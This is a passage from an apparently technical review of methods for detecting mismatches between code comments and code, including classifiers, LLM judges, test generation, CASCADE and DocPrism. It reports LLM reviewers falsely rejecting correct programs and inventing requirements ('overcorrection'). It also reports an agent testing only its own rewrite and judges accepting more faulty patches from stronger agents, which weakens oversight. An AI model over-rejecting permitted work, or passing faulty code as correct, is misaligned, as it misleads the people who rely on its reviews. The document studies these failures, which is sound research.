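This is a good reason to expect C4RLLaMA to miss real inconsistencies. It explains less well why the model flagged everything, because the code and comment in each consistent JITDATA pair did exist together, and ordinary functions ought to resemble those pairs. Other differences may have contributed. For example, every method in JITDATA had just been edited, while many ordinary functions have not changed in years. The experiment shows that the scores don't carry over, but it does not isolate the cause.

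Flagging everything may also be specific to that test. When Kiecker and colleagues retrained C4RLLaMA and ran it on the Java cases they had collected for CASCADE, it was more selective but still could not tell wrong comments from corrected ones. Given whole comments, it flagged 31% of the methods with inaccurate comments and 37% of the same methods after developers had corrected the comments. DocChecker had the same problem, flagging 77% and 81%.

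In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) looked for comments in the Linux kernel that mention functions which no longer exist, and they too report that C4RLLaMA transferred poorly to their task. The kernel is written in C rather than Java, and about 60% of the functions the comments mentioned had been defined in a different file. A classifier that receives only a comment and the code beside it cannot detect that somebody deleted a function elsewhere.

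### Code with no earlier version

A function that a model has just written from an intent comment has no earlier version, so only the post hoc column of the table applies. This rules out CCISolver and CARL-CCI, the two most recent systems. Presenting the whole function as added code would not fit the definition behind CARL-CCI. Nguyen and colleagues treat a comment as inconsistent if it corresponds to the code that an edit removed and not to the code that it added, and a new function has no removed code. Of the three remaining systems, the original post hoc networks had an F1 no better than that of flagging every pair, and DocChecker and C4RLLaMA could not separate accurate from inaccurate comments in real projects.

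Even a correct verdict from DocChecker or C4RLLaMA would be of limited help. For the sensor function, either could at best flag the comment and code as inconsistent, without identifying the missing ValueError. The person would have to find the problem by reading the code or infer it from the suggested new comment. Changing the comment is also the wrong repair. A model trained to make comments fit code might well delete the sentence "Raise ValueError if n is less than 1", which would resolve the mismatch by removing the person's requirement.

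A just-in-time classifier can help once an AI agent edits existing code, as in the earlier example where a model deleted the sensor function's check on n:

```python
    if n < 1:
        raise ValueError("n must be at least 1")
```

The deleted lines share "raise", "ValueError" and "n" with the comment, so even the untrained word-matching rule would flag this edit. It would also flag the edit if an agent only renamed the variable `readings`, which doesn't affect the comment's meaning. A trained classifier should be better at telling these two edits apart, and on JITDATA the best ones beat the rule by more than 20 F1 points. But that evidence so far comes from Java, and the sensor function is in Python.

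Just-in-time checks have another weakness with AI-written code, which is that they assume the comment correctly described the earlier version. Nguyen and colleagues list this assumption among the threats to their results. The assumption is reasonable when a programmer wrote the comment to describe finished code. But an intent comment is written before the code, and the model may never have satisfied it. The three-line sensor function, for example, never raised the required ValueError. If an agent later rewrites the line that computes the average, the edit doesn't involve ValueError, so it gives a just-in-time classifier no particular basis for flagging a mismatch. The original omission could therefore go undetected at every later edit.

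The typical mistakes probably differ too. Zhong and colleagues' examples of real inconsistencies from JITDATA include a method that now returns a different type of collection and a parameter renamed from `instant` to `partial`. In both, the comment still contains a word that the code has dropped. A model writing a function from a comment is less likely to get a name wrong than to omit a case or misinterpret a phrase such as "the last n readings".

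None of the papers on these five systems reports training or testing a classifier on model-written code that violates a human's comment. JITDATA dates from 2020, before language models wrote much code, so people wrote almost all of its methods. The closest examples are those GPT-4o wrote to train CCISolver, but they imitate stale comments, and the tests did not include them.

Commit histories can't supply the missing labels for newly generated code. JITDATA infers whether a comment was still true from whether a developer edited it, which is unreliable but provides labels without extra labelling work. No developer has yet made that decision about a function that a model has just written. To build a comparable dataset, researchers would have to collect intent comments, have models write the code, and then check whether each function does what its comment says, by careful reading or by running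 tests. Until someone does this, the accuracy of trained classifiers on intent comments is unknown, but their results on ordinary Java code suggest that it would be low.

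## Asking a language model whether the code matches

Someone can paste a comment and a function into a general-purpose language model and ask whether they match, without templates or labelled training pairs. Unlike a classifier, the model can also explain its answer.

With ordinary prompts, though, models flag most functions as inconsistent. Xu and colleagues tried several such prompts on their 1,991 functions in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, flagged 90–97% of the functions, depending on the prompt and the language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91%, even with a prompt that defined the three kinds of inconsistency and told it to ignore under-promises. A person checking every flag would have to read nearly all the code.

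Many of the complaints are under-promises, because a model asked to list "any inconsistencies" will list undocumented details too. Two of the researchers labelled a smaller set of 52 Python functions in full. There, 72% of Llama's complaints under the plainest prompt were under-promises, and only 7% were real errors. The most elaborate of the ordinary prompts told the model not to report under-promises and to quote the conflicting passages. This reduced under-promises to 28% of the complaints, but the model still flagged 98% of the functions, and only 10% of its complaints were real. About six in ten were simply wrong, which suggests that a model asked for inconsistencies will report them whether or not they exist.

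### One question for each kind of mismatch

DocPrism, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, gives the model a form to fill in. The form is in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and the model completes the fields in order:

1. It summarises the comment.
2. It summarises the code.
3. It answers yes or no to a question about over-promises. If it finds any, it quotes the passages and explains the problem.
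4. It does the same for direct mismatches. The question here is "Does the code correctly implement what is mentioned in the documentation?"
5. It does the same for under-promises.

An ordinary program then deletes everything from step 5 and displays the remaining complaints beside the highlighted code.

Each question comes right before the space for its answer, so the model doesn't have to apply definitions from much earlier in the prompt. The form also has a separate list for under-promises, which probably keeps many of them out of the other two lists. A separate program deletes the under-promises, so the method doesn't rely on the model following an instruction to omit them.

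Xu and colleagues tested these ideas separately on the 52 labelled functions. In one variant, the model labelled each complaint by type, and a program deleted the under-promises. This cut the share of flagged functions from 98% to 48%, but the model had mislabelled some under-promises as direct mismatches, so the program did not delete them. The full form cut the share to 14%. F1 was 0.22 with the plainest prompt and 0.77 with DocPrism.

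The published rates imply that only 6 of the 52 functions were inconsistent. The simplest prompt caught all 6 but wrongly flagged 43 others, while DocPrism caught 5 and wrongly flagged 2. (The paper lists DocPrism's recall as 0.71, but the F1 and accuracy it reports match a recall of 5 out of 6, or 0.83.) The drop in false alarms is far too large to be chance, but a different verdict on just one of the 6 inconsistent functions would change recall by 17 percentage points.

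On the full collection, DocPrism flagged 337 functions (17%). The researchers confirmed a real inconsistency in 211 of them, a precision of 0.63. Precision ranged from 0.56 for C++ to 0.70 for TypeScript. DocPrism often reports several inconsistencies in one function, and 58% of its 608 individual reports were correct. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the same form flagged 17–24% of functions, so the method does not depend on one model.

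The 11% base rate given earlier for ordinary open-source code comes from the 211 confirmed cases. It is a lower bound because nobody examined the 1,654 functions that DocPrism did not flag. If DocPrism's recall on the full collection was also about 0.83, the true rate would be nearer 13%. In 47% of the confirmed inconsistencies, the code did something different from what the comment described, and in 30% it lacked a feature the comment described. The rest mostly concerned names, parameters and types.

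### Where the false alarms come from

Xu and colleagues also sorted DocPrism's 256 wrong complaints by cause. In 48% of them, the cause was wrong reasoning, meaning that the model misunderstood the comment or the code, or gave a faulty explanation. For example, a comment in Tesseract, a text-recognition program, mentions that a routine is meant to be used with another. The model treated this background information as a feature and flagged the code for not implementing it.

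Another 35% arose because the model lacked information about what a called function does. For example, a function in the Python library Requests has the comment "Pretty-print the bug information as JSON" and gets that information by calling `info()`. The model could not see the code of `info()` and flagged the function because the connection to bug information was unclear. Under-promises that slipped through make up 10%. In the last 7%, the model described both the comment and the code correctly but failed to recognise that they matched. One comment mentioned "expiring" a client, and the model did not treat setting the client to `undefined` as expiring it.

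Missing information about called functions looks like the easiest of these problems to reduce, since a tool could include the functions' code in the prompt. Better models should make fewer reasoning errors, and Llama 3.1 is now old.

Filled in correctly for the sensor function, the form would look like this:

| Question | Answer | What DocPrism does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the comment describe behaviour that the code lacks? | Yes, the code never raises ValueError | Reports it |
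| Does the code correctly implement the comment? | It depends on what "the last n readings" means | Reports a mismatch only if the model takes it to mean the last n valid readings |
| Does the code do something the comment omits? | Yes, it divides by zero if none of the last n readings is valid | Deletes it |

The model can assess the function's main job, which a rule checker skips. But no field in the form asks whether the comment is ambiguous, so the model could report no problem simply because it interpreted the comment the same way the code does. It might also flag `is_valid`, whose code it cannot see.

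The person may also want to see the deleted row, which the model has already written. A version of DocPrism for intent comments could therefore list under-promises separately, so that the person could skim or ignore them.

### Judging a program against a requirement

In DocPrism's tests, people had written both the code and the comments, and the comments usually explained a finished function. Another line of research comes closer to intent comments because it uses programming exercises, where a short written requirement comes before the program. A model reads the requirement and one program, and answers whether the program meets the requirement.

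Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models only correct programs. When the prompt asked for just a yes or no, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the programs in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. When the prompt also asked it to explain any problem and fix the code, it accepted 11.0%.

Two other prompts raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate, to 72.0% and 85.4%. The first made the model list everything the requirement demands and check the items one by one. The second made it describe the required behaviour and the actual behaviour separately and then compare them. However, the experiment contained no faulty programs, so a prompt that merely made the model more lenient would also have raised the rate.

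In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen filled this gap by pairing each correct program with a faulty one. They tested five models on HumanEval and two other sets of exercises. By Farrag's averages of their results, the models wrongly rejected 41.9% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The share of faulty programs they wrongly accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Jin and Chen use the term overcorrection for this effect, in which a prompt that asks for repairs makes the model more inclined to find fault with the code. The rates depend on the set-up. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 experiment and 26.2% in the later one.

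Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In 14.1%, it enforced a requirement that was not in the exercise. Mistaken claims about boundary cases made up another 13.2%, and misreadings of the requirement made up 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

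Such cases can be hard to label. Suppose a model has added the missing ValueError to the sensor function, and a judge still rejects the function because it crashes when no recent reading is valid. Under Jin and Chen's scheme, the rejection would probably count as an added requirement, since the comment doesn't mention the case, but the person who wrote the comment might consider it a useful warning.

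### The replication with current models

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The replication used the original programs and prompts and added Java versions of the HumanEval exercises. Farrag first checked whether each program's label, correct or faulty, was accurate.

Many of the labels were poorly supported. In one of the three sets, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different exercises, so one bad label could count against a model several times. Of the 528 distinct faulty MBPP programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors that the prompts told the models to ignore. After an audit with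 stronger tests, 424 correct and 612 faulty programs remained.

On these programs, the models' false rejection rate was 10.6% when the prompt asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when it also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when it asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The false acceptance rate was 1.0% with the verdict-only prompt and 0.8% with the prompt that asked for all three.

Farrag then ran the rejected programs on inputs suggested by the models' explanations and the written requirements, which exposed the 79 defective programs mentioned earlier. One round of checks confirmed 39 of them, and in 29 of those cases a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. After Farrag removed the defective programs and restored a few that had been wrongly excluded, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation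 and a fix.

| Models and labels | False rejection, bare verdict | False rejection, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, defective programs removed | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The table shows roughly how much of the original finding was due to the older models and how much to the labels. With an explanation and a fix, the rate fell by about 55 percentage points in total, and 40 of these came with the change of models. In proportion, the two causes matter about equally, since the newer models cut the rate by a factor of 3.0 and better labels then cut what remained by a factor of 3.4.

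This division has limits because sampling settings and system prompts changed along with the models, and the audited rows also include Java. Farrag also did not run the older models on the cleaned labels, so their true rate of false rejection is unknown. It must still have been high, because bad labels would have affected the newer models too, yet they rejected only 20.3% of the same programs. Most of the original rejections were probably real mistakes by the older models.

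The lowest rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. Undiscovered defects in the accepted programs would make the models look better than they are. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect. Of the removed programs, 29 fail only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for its type. If those programs count as correct, the false rejection rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%.

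The replication also found overcorrection, but the baseline rate of false rejections was lower. Asking for an explanation and a fix increased false rejections by a factor of about 1.45 in the original study and 1.4 to 1.6 in the replication, depending on the labels. All six models rejected more correct programs under the longer prompt, but they differed widely in how strict they were. When asked only for a verdict, GLM 5.3 Flash falsely rejected 1.9% of correct programs on the audited labels, while GPT-6 Luna falsely rejected 24.8%. Stronger models in the same family also did better. With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

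Along with the extra false rejections, the person gets explanations and proposed fixes to check. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, another model judged that 99.5% of their explanations identified the actual defect. Of their proposed fixes for these programs, 93.1% passed the exercise's tests, or 85.1% where the tests were strongest. Someone who supervises code by its comments would probably accept two more false alarms per hundred correct functions to get this information. They should be more cautious about accepting the fixes, because when a model rejected a correct program, 28.9% of its fixes broke the program or didn't run.

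Some evidence from running the code did little to improve the verdicts. Farrag showed the models what each program returned for the examples printed in its requirement. With defective programs removed, false rejection fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A coding agent with permission to run Python accepted none of the faulty HumanEval programs but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewrite of the program, so it never tested whether the original was wrong.

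Jin and Chen had proposed a better use for the repair, a filter that runs the original program and the proposed fix on the same tests and generated inputs. If the two behave identically, or if only the fix fails, the filter cancels the rejection. This reduced their models' average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's replication, the filter cancelled only 62 of 195 rejections of audited Python programs, partly because many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 64 cases, the program and the fix gave different outputs for an input that the requirement allows, and in 57 of those the fix's output, not the program's, matched the requirement.

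### Reasons before verdicts

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same imbalance in hardware design. The benchmark has 114 specifications for small circuits, each with a correct and a faulty module in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. Twelve models judged one module at a time without running it. Eleven of them accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. The models rejected correct modules for familiar reasons, such as misapplying a Verilog rule or inventing a timing requirement.

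Mahmud's experiments with the prompt help explain why asking for explanations hurt in the earlier studies. The standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. On three models that usually give short answers, reversing this order raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling the models to trace the circuit's logic step by step did not help if the verdict still came first. In one case, Gemma 4 gave the verdict "correct" and then concluded in its explanation that the module was faulty.

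A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation can only inform a verdict that comes after it. Jin and Chen's longest prompt requires a YES or NO first, then an explanation only if the answer was NO. Both of their more successful prompts from 2025 put the analysis first. In Mahmud's tests, the order made little difference for models that already reason at length before they answer.

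Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model did not help either. Mahmud tried this with three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five answers agreed in 93–94% of cases, so the errors are mostly systematic.

Most of the faulty modules in *RTLReviewBench* are real mistakes by code-writing models, and these were harder to catch than planted ones. For 42 of the circuits, Mahmud had both a real mistake and an artificial one, which was made by changing a single operator or value. The twelve reviewing models together missed 28 of 504 real mistakes (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a model's own mistake is part of code that it generated to look right. Farrag's false acceptance rate of about 1% was measured largely on planted bugs, so the rate is probably higher for code that a model wrote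 from an intent comment.

### Larger programs and more capable writers

The studies of requirements all use short, self-contained programs and put the whole requirement in the prompt. The circuits in *RTLReviewBench* are 6 to 134 lines long. This setup is reasonably close to checking one function against one intent comment, as in the sensor example. However, the exercises' requirements are cleaner than most real comments, and the older exercises have been public for years, so models may have seen their solutions in training.

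Coding agents now often change several files at once when given a description of a problem. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve real issues in ten Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' official tests. The most common fault, found in 76 of the failed attempts, was leaving out something necessary.

One of the issues was a request for Django, a web framework, to reject any value other than True or False in a certain kind of database query. GPT-5.4 added a check that the value was in `(True, False)`, along with a test. The code still accepted the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True. The change looks right unless a reviewer knows this about Python and thinks to apply it here, since nothing in the change points to the number 1.

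Guo and colleagues had six models, all older or smaller than GPT-5.4, review such patches (sets of code changes). Given only the issue and the patch, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions in a development set, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of them. The researchers then added organised notes on what the issue required and what might be missing, without checking whether the notes were true. On a separate set of 122 attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the failures but also rejected 62% of the acceptable patches, so it barely distinguished between the two.

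When the reviewers received the results of the official tests instead, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 attempts correctly. Those tests also determined which attempts counted as failures, so the perfect score mainly confirms that a model can use a decisive result when given one. Nobody has yet written such tests for a new intent comment.

Stronger reviewers do better on large code, though estimates vary a lot. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents 1,800 review tasks from 100 code repositories. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code, and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. A bug counted as found only if it was among the agent's top five comments. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues tested agents on 584 proposed changes with known defects in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), and the strongest found about a third.

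The two benchmarks differ in their models, their bugs and probably their rules for what counts as a catch, so the gap is hard to interpret. *CR-Bench-v2* takes its defects from issues that projects later had to fix, and bugs that got past the original reviewers are likely to be harder to find. In both benchmarks, the agents looked for bugs in general. Checking a change against a comment is a narrower task and may be easier if the comment covers the behaviour that went wrong. Agents have particular trouble when it doesn't. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), agents resolved 60.7% of their stated tasks on average but handled only 14.8% of related defects that the task didn't mention.

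In the most worrying result for oversight, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that the more issues a coding agent resolved, the more often model judges accepted its failed patches. The same three models judged patches for 250 real issues from 35 versions of one agent, most of which differed in the underlying model. Each judge received the issue and the patch, and the projects' own tests determined whether the patch was correct.

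Li compared patches for the same issue, so the pattern isn't merely due to stronger agents failing on different issues. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, ranking the versions by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often their faulty patches were accepted, with an average correlation of 0.94. The study is observational and doesn't establish why this happens. Part of the effect could come from good patches that the official tests wrongly fail, which stronger agents may produce more often. But it is also plausible that a stronger model's faulty code looks more like correct code. If so, a judge that passes 1% of faulty code from today's models could pass a larger share from their successors, unless the judge improves too.

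## Generating tests from the comment and running them

A language model judge only reads the code, so it can accept a faulty function that looks right. Tests avoid this problem because they run the function and compare its result with the expected one. A model can write the tests from the comment alone, and if the code fails one, it may not do what the comment describes.

For the sensor function, a model might write these two tests:

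```python
def test_rejects_zero():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        average_last([10, 20, 30], 0)

def test_ignores_invalid():
    assert average_last([10, 99, 30, 50], 3) == 40
```

The first test passes only if the function raises ValueError. The code returns 20 instead, so the test fails and exposes the missing error. The second test expects 40 and passes because the code returns 40. But the comment also allows 30, and the same code would have failed if the model had written 30 as the expected value.

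A test oracle determines the correct output for a test input. Here the oracle is a model's interpretation of the comment, and the main difficulty is that this interpretation may be wrong. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write tests from specifications, sorts failed tests by cause. The test may check for something the specification doesn't require, the specification may be unclear on the point or contradict the intended behaviour, or the test may never reach the program, for example because an input file is missing. Any of these can make a correct program fail.

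A model that sees the code while it writes the tests may write tests that expect the code's existing behaviour, including its mistakes. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) supports working from a specification instead. In its experiment, a model wrote a program from a short request, and generated tests guided the repairs. A separate hand-written test suite, which no model saw, then checked the final program. The specification accounted for most of the generated tests' effectiveness, and splitting it into a checklist with one test per rule added only a little.

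### Test failures as evidence

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) introduced the method as "document testing" in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. They used it to check comments that models had written for existing code, so they took the code as the standard. Checking code against an intent comment uses the same tests but takes the comment as the standard.

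Three models wrote comments for 180 public Java methods, and the researchers labelled all 540 comments by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and at least half of those from StarCoder, an open model. The researchers then tried nine existing methods on 141 of the GPT-3.5 comments whose labels were clear. Four were inconsistency detectors (including DocChecker), four measured the similarity of texts or of text and code, and one was designed to catch false chatbot answers. None of the nine methods' results had a statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy. A weak relationship could go undetected in a sample of 141, but a good detector should have produced a significant result.

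In document testing, a model turns the comment into statements of the form "when [condition], then the method does [behaviour]" and writes three tests for each. Its input includes the method's name and parameters and some examples of how to set up the necessary objects, but not the method's code. According to one comment, for example, a method returned null for an unrecognised column. A generated test used a column called "UnknownCol" and the method threw an exception instead, so the failed test showed which statement was false.

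Accurate comments led to a significantly higher share of passing tests. To combine the results for one comment, Kang and colleagues used Bayes' rule. Let p₁ be the chance that a generated test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the chance that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. Each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). After taking logarithms and rescaling, a comment with P passes and F failures gets the score

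score = P − w·F, where w = log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁/p₂).

The paper prints this ratio upside down. If p₁ were 0.8 and p₂ were 0.6, w would be about 2.4, so one failure would outweigh two passes. The score worked best with w above 10. A high weight makes sense because a single false statement makes a comment inaccurate, even if every test of its other statements passes. The formula treats the tests as independent, although tests of the same misunderstood statement will tend to fail together.

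The score was informative but weak. Given one accurate and one inaccurate comment, it ranked the accurate one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes comments whose errors did not concern the code's behaviour. One cut-off removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of all comments were inaccurate, only about 45% of the comments it removed would be inaccurate.

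Some tests failed because they were faulty, even though the comments were accurate. One comment only marked a method as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The model inferred that calling the method would have no effect and wrote a test for that, which failed because the method still worked. Another set of tests failed because they tried to read a file that did not exist.

### Judging recorded behaviour

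*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) instead uses EvoSuite, an existing tool, to generate Java tests from the code and record what the code returns. A language model then judges whether each recorded result fits the documentation. In one example, the researchers had planted a bug in a method that extracts a package name from a class name. For the input "line.separator", EvoSuite recorded "ine", but according to the documentation the result should be "line".

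The model answers two questions five times each: whether a test that requires the result "ine" is correct, and whether a test that requires any other result is correct. It can answer "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable", and METAMON averages the ten answers into a score from −1 (a clear mismatch) to 1 (a clear match). Without the second question, negative scores were no better than chance at identifying wrong results.

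Lee and colleagues tested METAMON with GPT-3.5 on 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, half of which had a wrong result caused by a planted bug. Precision was 0.72 and recall was 0.48. With a stricter cut-off, precision rose to 0.93 but recall fell to 0.20. The error rates at the first cut-off would give a precision of about 0.22 if one pair in ten, rather than half, had a wrong result.

The researchers also examined 21 wrong results that the model had confidently accepted. They attributed 16 of them to poor reasoning, such as treating 1/2 as less than 1/3. Current models rarely make that kind of mistake, so the method would probably do better now.

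METAMON also has a weakness when the code omits a check. EvoSuite chooses inputs largely to exercise the code's branches, and a missing check has no branch. In the sensor function, no branch would lead such a tool to try n = 0. If it did try n = 0, it would record an ordinary number, and a model could easily detect the conflict with the comment, which requires an error. Tests written from the comment are more likely to include n = 0 because the comment mentions values below 1.

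### A second program as a filter

CASCADE, the tool by Kiecker and colleagues, writes tests from the documentation and then tries to filter out the bad ones. It does this by having the model write a second program from the same documentation. For each method, it works as follows:

1. The model lists the testable behaviours that the documentation describes, usually in the form "if [condition] then [behaviour]".
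2. The model writes a test for each behaviour.
3. CASCADE runs the tests on the original code. If they don't compile, the model gets three attempts to repair them. If they still don't compile, or if they all pass, CASCADE reports nothing.
4. If any test fails, the model receives the surrounding code with the method's body removed, and writes a new body from the documentation.
5. CASCADE runs the same tests on this second program.
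6. It reports an inconsistency if at least one test fails on the original and passes on the second program, and no test does the opposite.

The reasoning is that a test and a program generated separately from the same text are unlikely to agree by accident. If they agree and the original code differs from both, the original probably departs from the text.

The researchers' main example is the Java method mentioned earlier, `startsWithAny`, which checks whether a text starts with any item in a list. Its comment includes the words "case insensitive", but the method is case-sensitive. The comparison happens several calls deeper, so the error isn't visible in the method itself. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini whether the comment and code were inconsistent, it usually classified them as consistent.

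Tests of this method could have four outcomes:

| Original code | Second program | Example | What CASCADE does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | "HELLO World!" should match "hell" | Counts it as evidence of an inconsistency |
| Fails | Fails | "hello" should not match the list "h", "world", because it doesn't start with both | Ignores it, since the test is probably wrong |
| Passes | Fails | "Hello" should not match "a", but the second program always returns true | Reports nothing for the whole method, since the second program is probably wrong |
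| Passes | Passes | "hello" should match "hell" | Ignores it |

The third outcome can also come from a wrong test. One example in the paper shows this unintentionally, since it is presented as a test that fails on both programs. The test uses "Hello world!" and the list "h", "he", "world", and wrongly requires that there be no match. The original code is case-sensitive and finds no match, so the test passes. A correct case-insensitive program finds one, so the test fails. This one bad test would stop CASCADE from reporting the real inconsistency.

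The model wrote 8.4 tests per method on average. About 2.4 of them failed on the original code, and 2 of those also failed on the second program. Most individual failures therefore seem to be caused by problems in the tests rather than in the code.

### How well the filter works

The CASCADE benchmark contains 71 Java methods with inaccurate documentation and the same 71 methods after developers corrected it. It also has 743 other methods from the same classes, which the researchers presume to be consistent because nobody changed them in the same commit. That makes 814 consistent cases.

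On the 71 matched pairs, CASCADE flagged 15 of the inaccurate versions and 2 of the corrected ones. Its precision was 0.88, but its recall was 0.21, so it missed almost four in five inconsistencies. When the same model was simply asked about the documentation and code, its precision was only 0.53 to 0.59. Combining four such prompts by vote raised this to 0.61 at best.

Most misses occurred because the tests did not compile or because none of them checked the inaccurate statement. Better models should help with both. In the two false alarms, the tests and the second program relied on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation did not specify.

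When Kiecker and colleagues made one case in ten inconsistent, precision fell to 0.39. The base rate explains almost all of this. CASCADE wrongly flagged 31 of the 814 consistent cases, or 3.8%, and the precision formula then gives

precision = (0.10 × 0.21) / (0.10 × 0.21 + 0.90 × 0.038) ≈ 0.38.

At a base rate of 1%, the same calculation gives about 5%, or roughly one real inconsistency in every nineteen flags. Even a false alarm rate of 3.8% is high when inconsistencies are uncommon, as they are in well-maintained code.

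Without the second program, CASCADE would report every method that fails a test. The researchers measured this version on the matched pairs too:

| Version of CASCADE | Inaccurate versions flagged | Corrected versions flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failed test | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Test must pass on second program | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Also, no test may do the opposite | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

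Many of the simple version's 41 real finds were probably luck. In 46% of them, it still flagged the method after developers had corrected the documentation, which suggests that the tests had failed for some other reason. The other 22 or so flags disappeared after the correction, as did 13 of the full version's 15. If only these are counted, the filter discards about two fifths of the useful finds, rather than almost two thirds, and removes nearly all of the false alarms.

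Someone who receives hundreds of new functions a day might still prefer the simple version for risky code and the full version for the rest. But at a base rate of 10%, the simple version's error rates imply that about 15% of its alarms would be correct, and people tend to stop reading alarms that are usually wrong.

The researchers also ran earlier versions of CASCADE on real projects in Java, C# and Rust, mostly with an older model, GPT-4o mini. In the nine projects they list, it checked 7,756 functions and made 74 reports, of which 30 were correct (41% precision). They considered 17 of the 30 too minor to pass on and sent the other 13 to the developers, who had fixed 10 by publication.

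The checks produced about one report worth sending for every 600 functions. The yield should be higher for code that a model has just written, since these functions came mostly from mature libraries whose users had already found many of the errors. But vague documentation caused some of the false alarms, and a hurried two-sentence intent comment may be just as vague.

### When every program shares the misreading

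CASCADE's filter relies on the original code having a different source from the tests and the second program. In its benchmark, the code came from developers' commits dated 2004 to 2024. With an intent comment, a model writes the original code too, so all three are model interpretations of the same comment. If they share a misreading, every test passes.

The sensor function shows how this works. The original code returns 40 for the readings 10, 99, 30 and 50 with n = 3, but suppose the person wanted 30. The tests and the second program can each follow either meaning:

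| Expected value in the test | Second program returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | The test passes on both, so CASCADE reports nothing |
| 30 | 40 | The test fails on both, so CASCADE ignores it |
| 40 | 30 | The test passes only on the original, so CASCADE reports nothing for the whole function |
| 30 | 30 | The test fails only on the original, so CASCADE can report it |

CASCADE can catch the problem only if the model chooses the person's meaning for both the test and the second program. If it does so 20% of the time for each, independently, the chance of catching the problem is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the person had wanted 40, there would be the same 4% chance of a false alarm.

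In the third row, an ambiguity in the comment's first sentence can also hide a clear violation of the second. The test for ValueError fails on the original code and would normally pass on the second program, so CASCADE should report the missing error. But if the average test passes on the original and fails on the second program, CASCADE withholds that report as well. With the same invented numbers, this would happen 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of the time.

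Kiecker and colleagues found direct evidence of shared assumptions, which caused the false alarms on the matched pairs and most of those in the field trial. In these cases, the human-written code did not follow the models' assumption, so the mismatch became visible. If a model had written the code from the same text, it might well have made the same assumption. CASCADE would then have raised fewer false alarms, but also missed cases where the assumption was not what the person wanted.

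Both programs can also share an omission. If neither raises the required ValueError, the test for it fails on both, and CASCADE discards the test. The simple version without a second program would report the failure, so the filter is riskier when the same model writes all the code.

How often do a model's programs share a mistake? Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, provide an estimate. They generate several programs from one description and run them on the same inputs, with no expected outputs at all. The incoherence I is the probability that two of the programs, chosen at random, give different outputs for a random input. The error E is the probability that one random program gives the wrong output. If two programs differ, at least one must be wrong, so

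I ≤ E + E = 2E.

If the programs differ on 10% of inputs, for example, then the average program must be wrong on at least 5%. Disagreement gives a lower bound on the error but no upper bound, because ten identical wrong programs have an incoherence of zero.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and a hand-checked version of MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per exercise, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. When a model made an error on an exercise, its programs produced different outputs 69% of the time on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. In the remaining third or so, the test found no differences and so missed the errors.

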